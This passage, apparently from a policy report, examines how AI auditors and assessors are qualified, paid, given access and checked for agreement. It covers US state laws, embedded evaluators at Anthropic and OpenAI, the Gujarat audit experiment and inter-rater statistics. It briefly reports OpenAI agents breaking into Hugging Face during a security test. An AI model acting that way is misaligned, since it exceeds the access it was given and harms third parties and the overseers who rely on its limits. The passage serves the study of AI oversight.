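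The exemption means that accounting firms, which have long experience of checking evidence and managing conflicts of interest, don't have to follow two similar sets of rules. Smaller specialist firms may think it favors their larger competitors. Discipline could also be uneven. For most auditors, the agency can investigate a complaint, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. For accountants, the agency notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

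Both laws leave other statutes to determine which systems need an audit. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. If that does not change, the state could have a complete register in 2029 but few mandatory audits.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory without setting up a system for approving auditors. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

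A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers of frontier models must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law would not require an audit of the department's ranking system, even if the system used a frontier model.

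The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

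The developer decides whether an auditor meets these conditions. The audit provisions do not require a licence, a minimum number of experts or approval by the state. New York City likewise does not approve auditors under its rules on bias audits. A developer could choose a respected firm with ten safety specialists, or one that once hired a specialist for a month, and in either case argue that the firm has the required experience.

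Disclosure is the main check on a poor choice of auditor. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted report to the authorities. Outside experts could then check whether anyone on the team had tested a frontier model, if the redactions leave enough detail.

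Bramwell (2026) makes a sharper criticism in an accounting magazine column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objecting that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". This is mostly fair, because few organisations combine experience of formal audits with deep knowledge of frontier models. But the law allows an auditor to contract with outside experts, so an accounting firm could hire safety researchers for the technical parts. The researchers would need enough influence over the conclusions, since an accountant who signs the report might not recognise a serious technical problem.

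The skills the auditor needs also depend on how much the audit covers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) predicts that AI audits will involve complex judgements about model safety and whether protective measures work. The act requires a narrower report, in which the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

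Much of that compliance consists of following the developer's own published framework, in which the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor could truthfully report that a company followed its framework even if the thresholds were too high. Someone with ordinary audit skills can check whether a review meeting took place, but judging whether a threshold is sensible requires an understanding of the danger. The law also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It sets no qualifications for those assessors, although their work is technically harder than the auditor's.

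Some in the industry want a stronger duty. The California committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that a "qualified third party" should have to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the other three. Such a rule would need a more precise definition of "qualified" than the one in Illinois, because a failed test could block a model's release.

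Virginia may add a third approach, licensing. According to the Transparency Coalition, a state law directs a legislative commission to recommend how Virginia could license independent AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Licensing could include a test of auditors' skills before they start work, which neither California's register nor the Illinois audit duty requires.

### Certification bodies and a future profession

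Standards can also set conditions for assessors, even when no law requires assessors to meet them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for managing AI. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, for example by setting requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent.

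If the department's vendor has a certificate from an accredited body, a competent outsider has examined how the company manages its AI work, but not necessarily the ranking system itself. The related ISO/IEC 42007 covers how to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme for hiring software could specify which tests an assessor must run and who is qualified to run them.

China introduced a qualification for providers of AI security services in June 2026. Because the qualification concerns security, a buyer would need to check a supplier's ethical expertise separately.

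The British government's 2025 roadmap starts with individual assessors. It proposes a group of experts and professional bodies to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance work requires. These could later support professional certification or registration. Leaving certification and registration until later makes sense in a young market, because an official licence based on poor criteria could exclude good assessors and protect bad ones. Until a profession exists, a department buying an assessment must judge for itself whether a firm's experience is relevant. It could ask for a sample report and the names of the people who will do the work.

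Japan is also working on conformity assessment for AI, and its AI Safety Institute has involved companies in this work. Japan's 2025 AI law does not require companies to have their systems assessed, so demand for assessments will depend largely on whether customers ask for them.

The table compares the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who approves the assessor | What skills the assessor needs | Is the assessment compulsory? | What can happen after bad work |
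|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | A national authority | Knowledge of the relevant types of AI, their data and the Act | Yes, for some biometric systems and where product law requires it | The authority restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation |
| EU internal control | Nobody | The Act sets no test for the provider's assessors | Yes, for hiring and most other listed uses | Authorities can act against the provider |
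| California, independent verification organisation | The Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing metrics | No | The agency suspends or ends the designation |
| California, registered auditor | Nobody, but the auditor must register from 2029 | No test, but the team must have the necessary skills between them | Only if another law requires the audit | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, while the accountancy board investigates accountants |
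| Illinois, annual audit | The developer chooses | Demonstrated competence, including experience of engaging frontier safety experts | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | The audit provisions contain no procedure for removing an auditor |
| ISO/IEC 42006 certification body | An accreditation body | Competence in auditing AI management systems | No, unless a law or contract requires it | The accreditation body suspends or withdraws accreditation |
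| UK roadmap | Nobody yet | A skills framework is planned | No | No professional register yet exists from which to remove an assessor |

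## Payment, independence and access

A competent assessor can still reach a distorted result if the client controls the work. Suppose the vendor of the ranking system hires a firm to assess it. The vendor supplies the evidence, so it can hand over CVs for clerical posts, where the system does well, and withhold those for senior posts by calling them confidential. It reads the draft report and asks the firm to change "marks down women with career breaks" to "results vary between subgroups". It also mentions that it will soon need assessments of three more products, which gives the firm a financial reason to agree.

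The client's choice of assessor can distort the result even if every firm is honest. Suppose a borderline system has a 30% chance of passing with any one firm, because firms weigh the evidence differently. A vendor that commissions five independent assessments has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish a passing result and withhold the others. It would be cheaper to find out which firm has passed similar products and hire that one. California's new laws restrict conflicts of interest, but they let a company choose and pay its own auditor.

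### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on clients' influence over auditors comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. The regulator certifies the auditors and can disqualify any who file false reports. Each audit team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a plant must change its audit firm after three years.

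In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%.

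The researchers and the regulator tried a different system for two years. The sample was 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them in the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
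- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

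Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, the higher fee and the back-checks. They argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment does not show whether plants would accept a levy to pay for the pool.

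### What carries over to AI

Auditors face the same incentive wherever the client chooses and pays them. A regulator could back-check much of the technical work on AI by giving a second auditor the same applicant data and comparing the impact ratios, or by having another red team attack the same version of the system. This is easier to do for AI than for a plant's emissions, which change from day to day, because a vendor can keep an exact copy of the model that the first auditor tested.

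Back-checks work less well for ethical judgements. If two assessors disagree about whether a rejection letter is degrading, no test can establish who is right. Assessors who are paid a bonus for matching a second assessor might all learn to give the most common answer.

The effect on emissions also depended on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. New York's bias audit law does not require an employer to act on a low ratio, so more truthful audits there might change hiring much less.

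Random assignment needs enough qualified firms. The study used 42 audit firms in its first year, and more firms wanted to join than it could use. A regulator could probably find that many to audit hiring tools, but not to assess the most advanced AI models.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

Two leading AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

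OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. But Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms and concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise.

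| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What assessors see | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
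| What the company can have removed | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on the report | No veto over conclusions | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

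The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board can act on a problem that the public never learns about.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible sale of that size is a much bigger incentive than another year's audit fee, so OpenAI and Goodfire should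 disclose any such talks.

Access to staff is another weak point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

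Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could hold back a report until a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

### Redactions and favours

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted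 material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. Transluce is not taking a fee from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but an assessor who needs the company's permission to see anything still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, for example, the non-public evidence it used was company documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

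Such an assessor can still be critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly argued that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and wording. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access five months later. This is encouraging, but a finding that forced a company to cancel a profitable release would be a much harder test.

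### A $400,000 investigation

In August 2026 METR published an investigation for OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the work unusually openly. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide more complete data after they pointed out gaps.

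The team received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Three people could not read all this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI donated the model access they used, worth about $400,000. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* adds that the analysis used a model from the same family as one in the attack. Since models tend to rate their own text more favourably than people do, the team would ideally have repeated some of the analysis with another company's model.

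METR could have paid the $400,000 for model use itself. METR's *Updates* reports that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so the model use would have taken about 0.6% of that. A small assessor could not afford to refuse such a donation, and would have to examine fewer transcripts if the company limited it.

OpenAI set the dates and questions the investigation covered and excluded its own inquiry and planned fixes from its scope. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

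After feedback from OpenAI, METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR acknowledges knowing that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission shows that even an unpaid assessor can soften a report, although readers cannot tell how much the wording changed.

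### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

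| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect internally, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

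The pledges are voluntary, so a company that has hired no auditors by 31 December will face no penalty under the accord. The accord also sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December for a small study in 2028 and still meet the deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor who also has an interest in the matter, supports rules for the profession too. It argues that a credible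 market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

The low audit prices in Gujarat support the point about undercutting. But Gujarat already had qualified, certified auditors, and many of their reports were still false. Desai's main proposals would make bad assessors easier to identify, but clients would still choose and pay their assessors.

### Remedies and objections

**Pooled fees** are the most direct way to stop the client from paying the assessor. Vendors would pay a levy to a regulator, which would pay assessors a fixed rate. The main objection is cost. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice the market price. If a back-check costs as much as an audit, repeating a fifth of the audits brings the total to 54,000 rupees per plant, more than double what plants had been paying. Much of that increase would pay for work that some auditors had been skipping. A levy based on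 sales would protect small vendors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would provide a large share of the pool and could threaten to challenge the levy in court.

**Assignment by a regulator** would stop vendors from choosing a lenient firm. Companies could reasonably object that they would have to show trade secrets to someone they did not choose. Assessors have security problems of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves spent three weeks using a stolen METR key to consume model access that a developer had donated. METR found no evidence that the thieves reached sensitive information.

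Under existing arrangements, assessors already work on the company's premises and equipment, which reduces the risk of leaking its secrets. A company could also be allowed to reject an assigned assessor for a stated security problem or conflict of interest, with the regulator making the final decision. That would protect secrets without letting the company choose the assessor it prefers. For frontier models, the regulator might have only a few competent assessors to assign, so it would need to rotate them and help new ones gain experience.

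**Government testing** avoids private clients, and an agency with legal powers would not depend on a company's goodwill. But a government may want its national companies to succeed, or may be a customer itself, like the department in this case. Ministers could cut the agency's budget, replace its head or hold back an awkward report. The accord has a similar weakness, because the director of national intelligence, a political appointee, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. Public evaluators can also lose credibility for other reasons. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised American government testing. A fixed term for the agency's head, funding for several years and a legal duty to publish would make interference harder, though a determined government could still change the law.

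**Protected publication** would leave more of the present system in place. The law could give assessors a right to publish their conclusions, limit redactions to listed reasons and set a maximum delay, such as 90 days for an unfixed security flaw. Trade secrets are a problem, as some of the evidence Anthropic removed might have helped competitors. An independent reviewer could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. This is better than letting the company decide, but readers still could not check evidence that stays secret.

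GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Regular reports would make it harder to hide a bad result, because a missing report would be obvious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in better access and funding for assessors, but its warning about influence matches the Gujarat result, where plants had reason to fear a truthful report.

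Random back-checks and random assignment of auditors look practical now for hiring systems, because many firms can do the work and a second auditor can repeat the calculations. There are too few assessors of frontier models for random assignment to be useful, so guaranteed access for assessors and protected publication of their findings seem more urgent there.

The department can apply some of these remedies through its own purchasing rules. If four vendors bid, the department could charge each the same fee, draw one assessor by lot from a list approved by trade unions and disability organisations, and have that assessor test all four systems. The contract could require each vendor to keep a copy of the tested version for a back-check and to accept publication of the results, even if its bid loses.

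## Whether assessors agree

If the department draws its assessor by lot, a vendor cannot pick a lenient one, but two competent, independent assessors could still test the same ranking system and reach different conclusions. Researchers have measured such disagreement in a few studies of AI and have studied it for much longer in medical ethics.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 hiring systems. Each passes 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each assessor passed systems at random at that same rate, the chance that both would pass a given system would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both would fail it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.68.

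Cohen's kappa (κ) shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the assessors achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a common scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. The low figure here reflects real disagreement. Each assessor fails 20 systems, but only 10 systems fail with both, so a vendor that fails with one assessor has an even chance of passing with the other.

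Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every system passes. If two assessors each pass 95 of 100 systems and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16. It is also unstable in small samples. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters rated how ready seven AI governance mechanisms were for use, and changing one rating would have moved kappa by about 0.13. Assessors should therefore also report the percentage of systems on which they agree.

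On a scale such as 0 to 3, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close but not identical. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from error or differences between raters. An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor.

Many evaluators do not check whether assessors agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and finds that 26 report no measure of agreement corrected for chance, although five of the 55 had no ratings to check.

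### Ratings of the same AI system

Even assessors who work from the same files can disagree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects. They used the same frozen version of each project and a rubric that listed which files counted as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.41. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by one point, so kappa rose to 0.73 with a weighting that penalises large gaps most.

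The paper argues that such small gaps are unlikely to change the overall results much. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other gave some credit, so they differed over whether there was any evidence of the control. Under the paper's rules, a 0 on one essential control can be enough to give an attack the highest feasibility rating.

Security professionals also disagree about ordinary software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score four flaws each. The users split about 60 to 40 on whether an attack's effects would spread beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Three assessors could therefore realistically score the hidden instruction in a CV at 3.7, 5.3 and 7.5.

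Agreement was worse when experts judged whether a model's answers were safe and appropriate. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written rubric and practised together for 90 minutes before rating each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Disagreement was greatest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and smallest for answers about ADHD.

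The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict rater reported giving high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Each applied a clear standard fairly consistently, so asking them to be more careful would not have helped much.

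Three psychiatrists cannot represent their profession, and they saw single replies without a patient's history. But *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for clinicians who rated advice on diabetes. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272 for a single rater and 0.529 for the average of three. At that level of agreement, reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would require averaging about eight raters. Averaging cancels out random differences between raters, but it works badly when they hold different standards, because a 2 and a 4 average to a score that neither psychiatrist would defend.

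Some studies report much better agreement. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five people rated the benefits, risks and safeguards that 15 workshops had proposed, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.69 and 0.85. W measures only how closely the raters' rankings match. If one assessor scores three risks 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, W is 1, the maximum, although they disagree about every score. Agreement on order is enough for deciding which risk to tackle first, but not for deciding whether a system passes.

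People also seem to agree more on what a document requires than on what counts as a risk. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. It was highest for duties to produce documents and lowest where raters had to use their knowledge of AI to identify a risk source. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 150 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and which incidents to flag as worst cases.

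Assessors probably disagree most about borderline cases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the vulnerability of groups such as AI users and developers to 24 broad risks. They counted a consensus if 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% with a median of "moderately vulnerable". If assessors of individual systems follow the same pattern, they will agree on the obviously dangerous ones and disagree near the pass mark, where their decision matters most to the vendor.

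### One protocol and many ethics committees

Medical researchers have tested whether ethics committees agree by sending many of them the same application, an experiment that AI assessment mostly lacks. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, submitted one trial plan to 12 British committees. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions and would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. The committees had agreed to take part in the exercise but did not know which application was the test.

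Nine committees approved the plan and three rejected it, all three because of the opt-out. If the researchers had picked two of the 12 at random, they would have had a 41% chance of getting opposite decisions. Nine of the 12 had initially raised concerns about the opt-out, so several of those that approved the plan had shared the concern but accepted the researchers' answer.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers refused to drop the opt-out. In ordinary practice they could have added a consent form and probably satisfied all 12 committees. On the other hand, 61 of the 88 committees invited declined to take part, and those that accepted may have been more confident or better organised.

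Institutions can reach different decisions under the same national guidance. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of sepsis that needed approval in many countries. In Italy and Israel, local institutions interpreted national guidance differently, so only some of the hospitals that wanted to take part could. *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations* cites an earlier comparison in which members of the same committee agreed with one another, but different committees interpreted the same criteria differently. Agreement within one committee is therefore weak evidence that another would decide the same way.

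Committees agree on some protocols. The two protocols in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* were well accepted, although the time to a final decision ranged from 0 to 139 days. Some boards adopted an earlier board's decision, so not all of the approvals were independent.

The comparison with AI holds fairly well for China's ethics committees, which also judge a written application against broad criteria without fixed weights. They may disagree more than the British committees, which had worked under a national system since 1991. AI assessors have the advantage of being able to run the system to settle a factual dispute, such as whether it marks down career breaks. The Chinese authorities could learn a lot by sending one application for the ranking system to 12 service centres without telling them.

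### Platform audits in the EU

Several audit firms assess compliance with the same legal duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company complies, and its conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. The company must respond to any recommendations and justify any decision not to follow them.

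EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, compares the audits' conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. These articles require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, for example to fundamental rights and public health. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones, from FTI Consulting.

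The firms differed most clearly on what to do when the European Commission was already investigating a platform. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, since the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Auditors gave no opinion on the duties under investigation at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, whereas FTI gave its conclusions on X despite the Commission's investigation.

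FTI also interpreted one duty more broadly than X did. X limits the reach of some borderline posts instead of removing them, and it listed this policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to also consider the risk of leaving the posts up. KPMG, Deloitte and EY each advised a client to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. None of the three set a threshold for how risky a feature must be to need an assessment.

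Agreement is difficult partly because platforms help to set the standard. The report on the second audit of X (2025) makes the company responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks, as needed". Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* (2024) notes that platforms had decided some provisions did not impose obligations and left them out of the audits. Two firms could therefore audit different duties even if they agreed on every fact. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares how auditors handled the disclosure of paid influencer posts, calls for clearer shared benchmarks.

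These audits cannot show how often firms would disagree about the same platform, because each firm audited different platforms. X may have received negative conclusions because FTI was stricter or because X's compliance was worse. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, but BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The Commission could get a clearer answer by having two firms separately audit one duty on the same platform over the same period.

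### Why assessors disagree

Disagreement has four main causes, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | In the department's case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | Only one assessor received the scores for senior posts | Give both the same evidence |
| Different readings of a criterion | One counts a ten-second glance at a CV as human review and the other does not | Define the term and add examples |
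| Different weights | Both find strong security and an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, but only one would approve the system | Have the responsible authority set the priority and publish it |
| Error | One assessor copies a figure from the wrong column | Check the work and repeat a sample |

The two assessors of security controls had the same files. Most of their disagreements were about how to read a criterion when a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it. The psychiatrists differed in both interpretation and weighting. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether people would seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. The flaws scored with CVSS had not changed after nine months, so error or shifting standards must explain much of the change in their scores.

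The department could find out why two assessors disagree by having them work separately, record the evidence they used, how they understood each criterion and the rating they gave, and then compare notes. If one changes a rating after seeing a file they had overlooked, the disagreement came from missing evidence. If they agree once someone defines "human review", the criterion was unclear. Any disagreement that remains is probably about how much weight to give each factor. If they discussed only the final ratings, the more junior assessor might just give way, and the department wouldn't learn the cause.

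Agreement measured on one model may also not hold for a new one. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about the AI's limits when they rated GPT-5's answers than when they rated Claude 4 Sonnet's. If the vendor replaces the language model in the ranking system, the department should check again how well its assessors agree.

### What training, examples and rubrics change

Good evidence on whether training helps is scarce, because these AI studies did not randomly give some assessors training and others none. The psychiatrists disagreed badly after 90 minutes of practice, but they might have disagreed even more without it. Wunder and colleagues found that attending an official CVSS course had no effect on accuracy, but only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the course for the version they were using, far too few to detect a modest benefit. People who used the official documentation while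 scoring did better, as did those who knew how it handled particular cases, but they may simply have been more careful.

Worked examples look promising. In *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large company test a web tool for classifying AI systems under the AI Act. The employees struggled with the legal definitions, and clear explanations and practical examples helped them through the process. The study examined how people used the tool and what they thought of it, but did not test whether two people would put the same system in the same class.

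In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 94% of ethics committee members expected special training to improve decisions, and 89% thought new guidelines could do so. These are opinions, and the Italian and Israeli committees show that guidance may not be enough if each institution interprets it alone.

Assessors can also exchange reasons before giving a final rating. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and arguments, and may then revise their own. This can remove disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions, and anonymity reduces the pressure to follow a senior colleague. Two rounds would probably be worth the small extra cost for the department, provided that it keeps the original ratings so that people can tell whether the assessors agreed independently.

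A rubric can include a rule for ambiguous cases. The two security assessors gave the lower score whenever the evidence remained unclear. Such a rule makes results more consistent and gives vendors a reason to supply better evidence, but a vendor with a good safeguard and poor records would score badly.

Chinese authorities could use their planned database of ethics cases to test worked examples properly. They could give half of the committees ten decided cases and the other half only the six criteria, then ask all of them to review the same five new applications.

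### When agreement is misleading

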